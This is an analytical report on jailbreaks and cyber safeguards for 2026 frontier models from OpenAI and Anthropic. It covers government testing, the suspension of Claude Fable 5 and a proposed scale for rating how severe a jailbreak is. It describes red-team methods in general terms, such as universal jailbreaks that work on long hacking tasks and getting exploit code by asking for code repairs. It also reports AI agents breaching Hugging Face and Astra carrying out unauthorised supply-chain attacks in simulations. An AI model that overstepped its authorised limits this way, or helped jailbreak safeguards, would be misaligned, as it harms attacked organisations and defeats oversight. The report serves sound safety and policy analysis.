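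A jailbroken GPT-5.5 would have been useful to criminals. The security firm Irregular found that the model significantly helped novice and moderately skilled hackers, and could sometimes help experts. In UK AISI's tests before the launch, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had never done. But it failed a simulation of an industrial control system, which no model had completed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders. The tests suggest that GPT-5.5 could help someone break into a small, badly defended company, but they don't provide evidence that it could help someone shut down a power station.

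### More testing for GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much more heavily. Four private red-teaming companies started work on 3 June, five weeks before the general release on 9 July, and OpenAI continued testing during a limited preview. The four companies, like UK AISI, could see the output of the classifiers and the monitoring system for each request. OpenAI says it fixed everything the four companies found, but UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round.

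OpenAI ran an automated search that used more than 700,000 GPU hours and produced a jailbreak that at first succeeded on 10% of tasks from CyberGym, a set of hacking tests that can each take hundreds of actions, such as running a program. The success rate fell to zero as OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. With blocking switched off, the jailbreak solved 83% of the tasks, so even before the fixes the safeguards stopped about seven of every eight tasks that the model could otherwise have completed.

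The 10% figure helps to show how safeguards work on long tasks. Suppose that each task takes 200 actions, that the safeguards check every action independently, and that a single block ends the task (these are simplifying assumptions). If p is the chance that the jailbreak gets past one check, then

83% × p²⁰⁰ = 10%

which makes p about 98.9%. The safeguards could therefore stop most of the tasks while catching only about one action in a hundred. This supports OpenAI's argument about long attacks, unless blocked attackers can retry.

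The later fall to 0% applied to one jailbreak that OpenAI had already found and could study. UK AISI expected more testing to reveal jailbreaks similar to its own.

### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave several reasons for judging the risk acceptable. An attacker would have to get past safeguards at many stages, the company would keep searching for jailbreaks and fixing them after launch, and it would reserve the most sensitive abilities for trusted users. It also thought defenders would gain more from the model than attackers.

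The first reason is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's results, because the institute's jailbreaks were universal and worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

The model's limited abilities gave OpenAI a better argument. In an open-ended test on widely used, well-protected software, GPT-5.6 Sol spent days looking for flaws and found some promising ones, but never turned them into a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model was bad at judging which leads to pursue. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover serious unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system, but that GPT-5.5 had already found the worst of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of Irregular's nine hardest challenges.

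Someone who jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore still have needed a lot of skill to cause any of the three catastrophes OpenAI was concerned about. That was a reasonable basis for release if only catastrophic harm counts. The same reasoning could not justify releasing a model that could complete such attacks by itself.

### What OpenAI paused for Astra

Within a month, OpenAI thought it might have such a model. Its most visible safety problem that summer, though, was a breach unrelated to jailbreaks. During a hacking test, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra.

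OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it isolated its training systems from outside networks and improved monitoring. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Some larger training runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold beyond the two weeks. OpenAI restarted the main one on 28 August, when new security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

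These pauses show that a leading company can stop training for weeks without abandoning a model. OpenAI stopped mainly because it was worried about what its models might do without permission, not because they were too easy to jailbreak. Jailbreaks were part of the reason it delayed Astra's release while it strengthened protections against both misuse and unauthorised actions. It released Astra 27 days after the August warning.

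### Evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's experts tested Astra by giving it a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but not give it ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack from them in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain greater control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

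Irregular's results were less clear. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still made the cautious choice and classed Astra as Critical.

OpenAI also changed its threat model for Astra. With GPT-5.6, it had worried relatively little about jailbreaks that worked for only one task. With Astra, it still gave priority to reusable jailbreaks, but it also counted narrow ones that enabled an important step towards severe harm. This makes sense because Astra can do so much in one task that an attacker might need only one successful jailbreak. OpenAI also began to consider attackers who spread harmless-looking steps across several accounts or take over a trusted user's account.

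### Stronger refusals and further tests

Most of GPT-5.6's new protection came from classifiers, including some that examined the model's internal activity. The model's own resistance to jailbreaks was about the same as GPT-5.5's. For Astra, OpenAI kept the classifiers and also trained the model to resist more kinds of attack and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed risky. The monitoring system also examined more context for those accounts. A separate monitor read Astra's reasoning and actions, and could pause or end a task if the model seemed to be doing something the user hadn't authorised.

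OpenAI tested the trained refusals on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with the classifiers switched off:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe-risk biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI used attacks that its systems had designed to defeat earlier models. However, half of the attacks came from a system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised that system's methods. About one in twelve of the hacking prompts still worked when the model's trained refusals were the only safeguard.

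OpenAI then tested Astra with all its safeguards. Known hacking jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits in its main test, but a search for new techniques found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these techniques and said it was still testing the protections. OpenAI measured 200,000 GPU hours for one part of the search. That figure leaves out the attacking models' computing time, and OpenAI had made its attacks more efficient, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

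Four private red-teaming organisations also tried to jailbreak Astra. None found a technique that met OpenAI's criteria, which required unlocking blocked behaviour while preserving enough of the model's ability. In SecureBio's tests, the protected version refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's answers to the other 17.1% may have been of little use to an attacker, so the share of dangerous answers may be lower. Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol.

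The most important missing test is a jailbreak test by UK AISI, which had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's description of its safeguard tests for Astra doesn't mention one, and the list of posts on UK AISI's website in late November didn't include one, though the institute may have done one privately. On 28 September it published a different test, in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had reported at launch that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised limits. The two results come from different tests, but the disagreement is a good reason to want outside checks on the jailbreak results too.

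### What the public version refused to do

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but did not give everyone its full hacking abilities. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version could review code for security problems and fix them, but OpenAI said the model would refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw. A small group of testers got more advanced access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

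In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. For authorised mock attacks on computer systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI had therefore withheld much of Astra's dangerous capability, but only through safeguards. The capability was still in the model that the public used, and a good enough jailbreak could unlock it.

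OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users could sometimes review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task run through the programming interface would stop.

### Later models

On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither reached the Critical level, so the company gave them GPT-5.6's safeguards instead of Astra's stricter ones. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists later documents for GPT-6.1 Terra and a specialised model called GPT-6 Cyber.

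Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, SecureBio found a weakness in the model's trained biology refusals, and OpenAI fixed it. The original Astra didn't have this weakness, so a company can't rely on Astra's results when it releases Astra's successors. The weakness is the clearest evidence of a change between the two models, but it doesn't show whether the hacking safeguards became weaker or stronger.

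### How the releases compare with the five bars

The table applies the five bars to each model at its launch. For bar C it again uses a minimum attack cost of $30,000.

| Bar | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No jailbreaks | Fails | Fails | Almost certainly fails |
| B. No known universal jailbreak | Unclear, because UK AISI couldn't check the fix | Passes only if OpenAI's last fixes worked | Passes on the published tests |
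| C. Attack cost above $30,000 | Fails, unless the unchecked fix raised the cost | Fails for testers with inside access; unproven for others | Unproven |
| D. Residual risk below a limit | Passes in OpenAI's judgement | Passes in OpenAI's judgement | Passes in OpenAI's judgement |
| E. No more risk than available models | Probably fails if jailbroken | Probably fails if jailbroken, by a small margin | Fails by a wide margin if jailbroken |

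At a hypothetical $200 an hour, UK AISI's six hours of work on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, well below the $30,000 minimum. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute needed only hours in many cases, but it had information a criminal would not. FAR.AI's blind search put the cost above $14,200, but that lower bound is too low to show that the model meets the minimum. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for Astra.

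Bar B is too lenient on GPT-5.6. A regulator checking on launch day might have passed the model because OpenAI had blocked every jailbreak it knew about. But the regulator would also have known that UK AISI had jailbroken the model in every round of testing and expected to do so again. A better version of bar B would require at least one full round of testing in which skilled outsiders found no universal jailbreak. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 would both have failed. Astra would have passed if the four private teams that tested it were skilled enough, which is hard to know without a test by UK AISI.

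OpenAI reached the same verdict on bar D three times, though its reasons changed. GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to complete the most serious attacks, so OpenAI could be wrong about how easily people can jailbreak it and still be right that a catastrophe is unlikely. Astra's limitations offer much less protection if OpenAI is wrong about its safeguards. The evidence about safeguards should therefore have been much stronger for Astra than for GPT-5.6. It was only somewhat stronger, because the private teams found no serious jailbreak but OpenAI's own search found new ones.

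### Objections to the releases

Forkast, a news site, objected that the US government had shut down Fable 5 in June over a jailbreak but let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in July, even though the jailbreaks UK AISI found in it might be more serious. The comparison is partly fair, because the jailbreak reported in Fable 5 was narrow, while those in GPT-5.6 were universal and worked on long tasks. But UK AISI had privileged access, and it reported its findings to OpenAI in time for the company to respond before launch. The objection also applies more to the government than to OpenAI, and the inconsistency could equally mean that officials were too strict with Fable 5.

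Forkast's second objection is that a model can be dangerous without completing an attack, because it can do the slow early work of finding flaws. OpenAI responds that its safeguards block large-scale searches for flaws by users outside its trusted programmes. Those blocks would be enough if they held, but UK AISI's jailbreaks unlocked a set of tasks that included finding flaws.

In a commentary on the GPT-5.6 system card, thezvi raises the dual-use problem that an attacker can get useful help just by asking the model to fix code. OpenAI accepts some of this risk. It lets people use the model to look for flaws in code when a human directs the work, because it thinks wide access to such help currently benefits defenders more than attackers. That may have been true of GPT-5.6, which was better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. It is less convincing for Astra, which could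 exploit them too, so OpenAI put tighter limits on what the public could do with it.

A more basic objection is that OpenAI decided for itself whether the evidence was good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on an internal report, and the public saw only a summary. OpenAI says the full report contains details that could help attackers, which is a fair reason not to publish it. But it had already shared confidential details of its safeguards with UK AISI, so the need for secrecy doesn't explain why it launched GPT-5.5 before the institute could check the fix.

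## The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5

Like OpenAI, Anthropic decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough, in its case for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days after the launch, the US government in effect overruled that decision because of a reported jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

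### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. As part of the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a company could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

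Both parts concern what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work, so two equally capable models would get the same designation even if one took months to jailbreak and the other took minutes.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Axios' *Scoop* attributes this provision to David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, who feared that the biggest companies would come to control a licensing system. But the order does not change government departments' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to require a licence.

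### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to vetted partners. The company received the government's order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Anthropic to place both models under export controls, which require a licence to share sensitive technology with foreigners. The controls covered every country outside the US and every foreign national inside it, including those employed by Anthropic.

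Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that blocking direct logins would not be enough to comply, because a foreign employee might use a controlled model through a company's internal software without knowing it.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

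Export controls are poorly suited to addressing jailbreaks because they restrict access by nationality. The order cut off all users only because Anthropic couldn't check their nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian hospital's security team would have lost access.

### The officials' case

An administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic says the report concerned Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, which may explain the difference. The official also said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that Anthropic did not. CNAS reports that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted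 partner".

The NSA reportedly concluded that users could disable Fable 5's guardrails, and officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could get around. Taken literally, that demand is bar A, which no useful model is likely to meet.

The official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If those systems would be much harder to attack in July than in June, a delay would reduce the expected harm even if Fable 5's safeguards never improved. The executive order had given agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritise their cyber defences. The controls ended two days before that deadline, so the timing is as consistent with this explanation as with Anthropic having solved the problem.

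Officials had grounds for concern. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. CNAS notes that Anthropic's launch documents described a jailbreak that UK AISI developed within hours for single exchanges and extended to long tasks within days. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not count UK AISI's as one.

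A short suspension while experts checked a credible report would have been defensible. The government's letter is harder to justify because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it gave no specific details of the danger. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and had to work out which report was behind the order. Without a written description of the fault, Anthropic could not easily correct it.

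Anthropic says that US officials, UK AISI and private companies spent thousands of hours in total testing the model's safeguards before launch.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Neither the report nor the government's technical analysis of it is public, so outsiders rely on accounts from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. Anthropic showed Moussouris the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report.

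By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Anthropic's two accounts differ slightly. On 12 June it said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be what Moussouris calls a test script, because a programmer can check a repair by trying to trigger the original flaw. Code that a defender considers routine maintenance can therefore look like a weapon to an official.

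Anthropic then tried the tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

This is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't establish what else the technique could have done, because weak models can find easy flaws too. To learn whether the technique gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, someone would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities but describes no test of that kind.

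Moussouris went further and denied there had been any failure. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she described the behaviour as "the model working as intended" and said that Anthropic was not paying her. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

Moussouris's objection to the order also drew on experience. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered people who report software flaws and respond to break-ins. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

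She said the other security experts who signed the open letter with her had not read the Amazon report. The letter is therefore strong evidence that defenders valued the model, but it adds nothing to what she and Anthropic had said about the jailbreak.

### What ended the dispute

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they considered both "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's researchers thought highly of the earlier safeguards, which the government had just treated as inadequate.

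The fix also caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the reported technique almost completely, contrary to her first prediction, but she was right about the side effect.

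The fix probably didn't make anyone safer. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. An attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment might therefore get the same answer from Opus 4.8. The classifier would help more if the technique could also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, but the published tests don't show whether it could.

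Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would:

- give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff to help test them;
- notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks, and let them test the repairs;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research; and
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company describes these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It does not say the government demanded them in return for lifting the controls. The first two would address a weakness in how the dispute began, because officials who could test a reported jailbreak themselves would not have to choose between a rival company's report and the developer's denial.

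### Which bar Fable 5 met

The table compares Fable 5 when the government suspended it with Fable 5 when it returned, again using $30,000 for bar C.

| Bar | 12 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| A. No jailbreaks | Fails | Fails |
| B. No known universal jailbreak | Passes, by Anthropic's account | Passes, by Anthropic's account |
| C. Attack cost above $30,000 | Unproven | Unproven |
| D. Residual risk below a limit | No published estimate | No published estimate |
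| E. No more risk than available models | Passes for the reported technique | Passes for the reported technique |

None of the verdicts changed. FAR.AI's test later in July supported the pass on bar B but was too small to settle bar C.

The change was that Anthropic had blocked one reported technique. In practice, the government seems to have applied a sixth standard, under which a company must fix each jailbreak that officials learn about. This standard is much easier to meet than bar A, and it gives the company a definite task. But meeting it is little evidence that a model will resist the next jailbreak, and the burden is greatest for whichever model researchers happen to examine. The standard also ignores severity, so a company could lose a product over a technique that adds nothing to what attackers can already do.

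### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute had escalated partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted defenders. The resulting Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale grades a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
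|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
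| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on the quality of the answers as well as their subject. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to identify those two, so the score falls.

Reviewers add up the four scores and convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the level, for example if no quick repair is possible or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous, but may not lower it.

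Anthropic illustrates the first rule with its Log4Shell example. Suppose a jailbreak lets a model find that flaw and nothing else. With invented scores for each axis, the grading might look like this:

| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 2 | Not scored |
| Result | 9 points, and reviewers could raise the level | CJS-0 |

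The model does exactly the same thing in both columns, but other tools have caught up with it.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that shut down Fable 5 would also be CJS-0, since every model it tried could produce the same exploit.

### Weak points of the scale

Soon after a dispute over one of its models, Anthropic published a scale on which that model's jailbreak scores zero. The companies that drafted the scale sell the models it would grade or supply the computers that run them. Giving a zero to a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is reasonable, because such a jailbreak does little harm. But the score depends heavily on one judgement about capability gain, and the developer has an obvious interest in a low score. The scale's ban on lowering a score gives no protection if the first score is too low.

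Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this problem at FAR.AI, which Gleave leads and which tests many companies' models before release. They say developers dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. A common scale would make those disputes clearer but would not settle them unless someone independent did the grading.

CNAS would give that job to CAISI and the NSA, with four different axes: how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the content it unlocks is, how far the technique has spread, and how deep it goes. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. The CJS scale has no separate axis for depth, which is a significant gap because a technique that fails after one exchange is much less useful for a long attack than one that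 lasts for hundreds. Government graders would have their own bias, however, as officials may prefer to overrate a danger than be blamed for missing it.

Adding up the scores can also rank a jailbreak above one that could do far more damage. Suppose one jailbreak gives attackers a trivial advantage (1) but is broad (4), easy to use (4) and public (4), for a total of 13. Another lets an expert find a devastating flaw (4) but is narrow (0), awkward to use (1) and secret (0), for a total of 5. Reviewers can correct this by raising the second jailbreak's score, but that relies on their discretion, which a common scale is supposed to reduce.

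A score can also become too low or too high over time. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, but one leak could give it the highest score. Its score for capability gain falls as other models catch up. Suppose two companies release models with the same new hacking ability, and researchers jailbreak both in the same week. If each company may count the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks could score zero. Graders would need a rule against using one company's failure to excuse another's.

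*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, defends the idea of a common scale for jailbreaks, similar to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. It argues that if a security problem will never be fully solved, people need a common way to decide which cases to fix first. That is a good reason to have a scale, but deciding what to fix first is different from deciding whether to recall a model. Anthropic says it will begin emergency measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It does not propose a level at which a government should suspend a model, so officials could not have decided what to do in June from the CJS scale alone.

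By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by how much capability they add, their scope and how easily people can deploy them. These criteria resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum is an industry body, so wider adoption does not remove the conflict of interest.

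### Federal power since June

The White House met the executive order's deadline for its testing framework. Before a model is released to the public, the voluntary tests measure what it could do in a cyberattack (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). But officials would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

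Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the plan would leave out open models. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to spare small developers the expense of a review, but it is a serious omission if the aim is to prevent misuse. If an open-weight model had hacking abilities that no other available model matched, a review before release would be the government's last chance to act.

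Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right had called for the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. The government could still publish who does the testing, how long it takes and how a company can challenge the result. Anthropic's main complaint in June was that it had no such process.

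Congress has considered giving the government a clearer power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would do this, and that the bill would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Anthropic has asked for this kind of power. Whether the bill would have prevented the June dispute depends on how it defines "unsafe". A definition based on whether anyone can jailbreak a model would repeat the problem with bar A.

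Another proposal, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would apply earlier. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department would decide what counts as advanced and have complete access to the companies' systems and data centres. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support the bill. Democrats won a majority in Congress in November, but Wilkins is unsure whether the party's moderates will back it.

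Unless Congress passes a law of this kind, the June suspension is the government's most direct precedent for stopping a release. The executive order doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls again, and neither the order nor the public record of the Fable 5 case specifies how robust a company's safeguards must be to avoid those controls.

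## Restricting access and monitoring use

The government has not defined how robust safeguards must be, but AI companies have adopted other protections. They limit who can use a model's most dangerous abilities, try to keep some abilities out of the model, and watch for misuse. One of these measures could replace a robustness requirement if it would still protect people after somebody posted a universal jailbreak online. Otherwise, the measure itself depends on robust safeguards.

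### One model, two products

Anthropic offers the same model to vetted users as Mythos and to the public as Fable, with different safeguards. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers redirected flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions had no redirected requests, and in those Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

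Passing a request to a weaker model protects people only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But Opus 4.8 could reproduce everything in the report that led to Fable 5's suspension, so this safeguard withholds only what Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't.

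That difference may shrink as the weaker models improve. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, while Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. If Anthropic passed risky requests to Opus 5.5, it would have to guard that model almost as carefully as Fable.

Anthropic has also changed which requests it blocks. In September 2026, it announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the public model could now look for software flaws but still could not write exploits for them. Partly because of this change, the hacking safeguards interrupted programming sessions about 60% less often. Requests for penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) still went to an Opus model.

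Wherever Anthropic draws the line, Fable's safety depends on its classifiers. The public model has Mythos's abilities, so a universal jailbreak would give attackers roughly what vetted users have. In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such abilities generally. When it launched Fable 5 a few days later, it said its safeguards were "now robust enough".

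Anthropic supported that judgement with jailbreak tests. Outside testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another partner sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. A regulator enforcing a robustness requirement would want the same kind of evidence, so the Fable design is a way to meet such a requirement and can't replace it.

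If Anthropic had released only Mythos, and only to vetted users, a jailbreak posted online would be useless to almost everyone who read it, because they would have no account. Restricting access this way can therefore replace most of a robustness requirement, provided the company gives accounts to the right people.

OpenAI's design falls between the two. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes two levels of vetted access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer safeguards against hacking, though the model may still refuse some requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Someone who jailbreaks the public model can't reach skills that only GPT-5.6-Cyber has. Training a separate model costs more than putting different safeguards on the same one, but it makes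 the public model's safety less dependent on its classifiers.

### How companies check users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
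| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must also show that they do red teaming, for example with a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

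OpenAI publishes less about its checks. For cybersecurity, individuals can seek access by verifying their identity, and organisations can apply for their teams. Individuals must also turn on stronger account security, and OpenAI restricts access for high-risk organisations and countries. Its biology programme admits only organisations, after reviewing each one and its intended use of the model.

Companies still restrict what vetted users can do. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at all three levels of access. With Daybreak Blue access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and patching flaws, but only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced hacking. A vetted user might use a jailbreak to get around the remaining restrictions, so the safeguards on whatever a company withholds from vetted users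 still need to resist jailbreaks.

### False identities, stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker who can't jailbreak a public model might try to get a vetted account. Where companies don't check identities, fake accounts are common, and Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of them. Requiring a photo ID and a selfie makes it much harder to open accounts in bulk. But a criminal can have a genuine passport, so proof of identity is weak evidence of good intentions. A history of authorised security work is better evidence and harder to fake, so it makes sense to require it for the more dangerous abilities.

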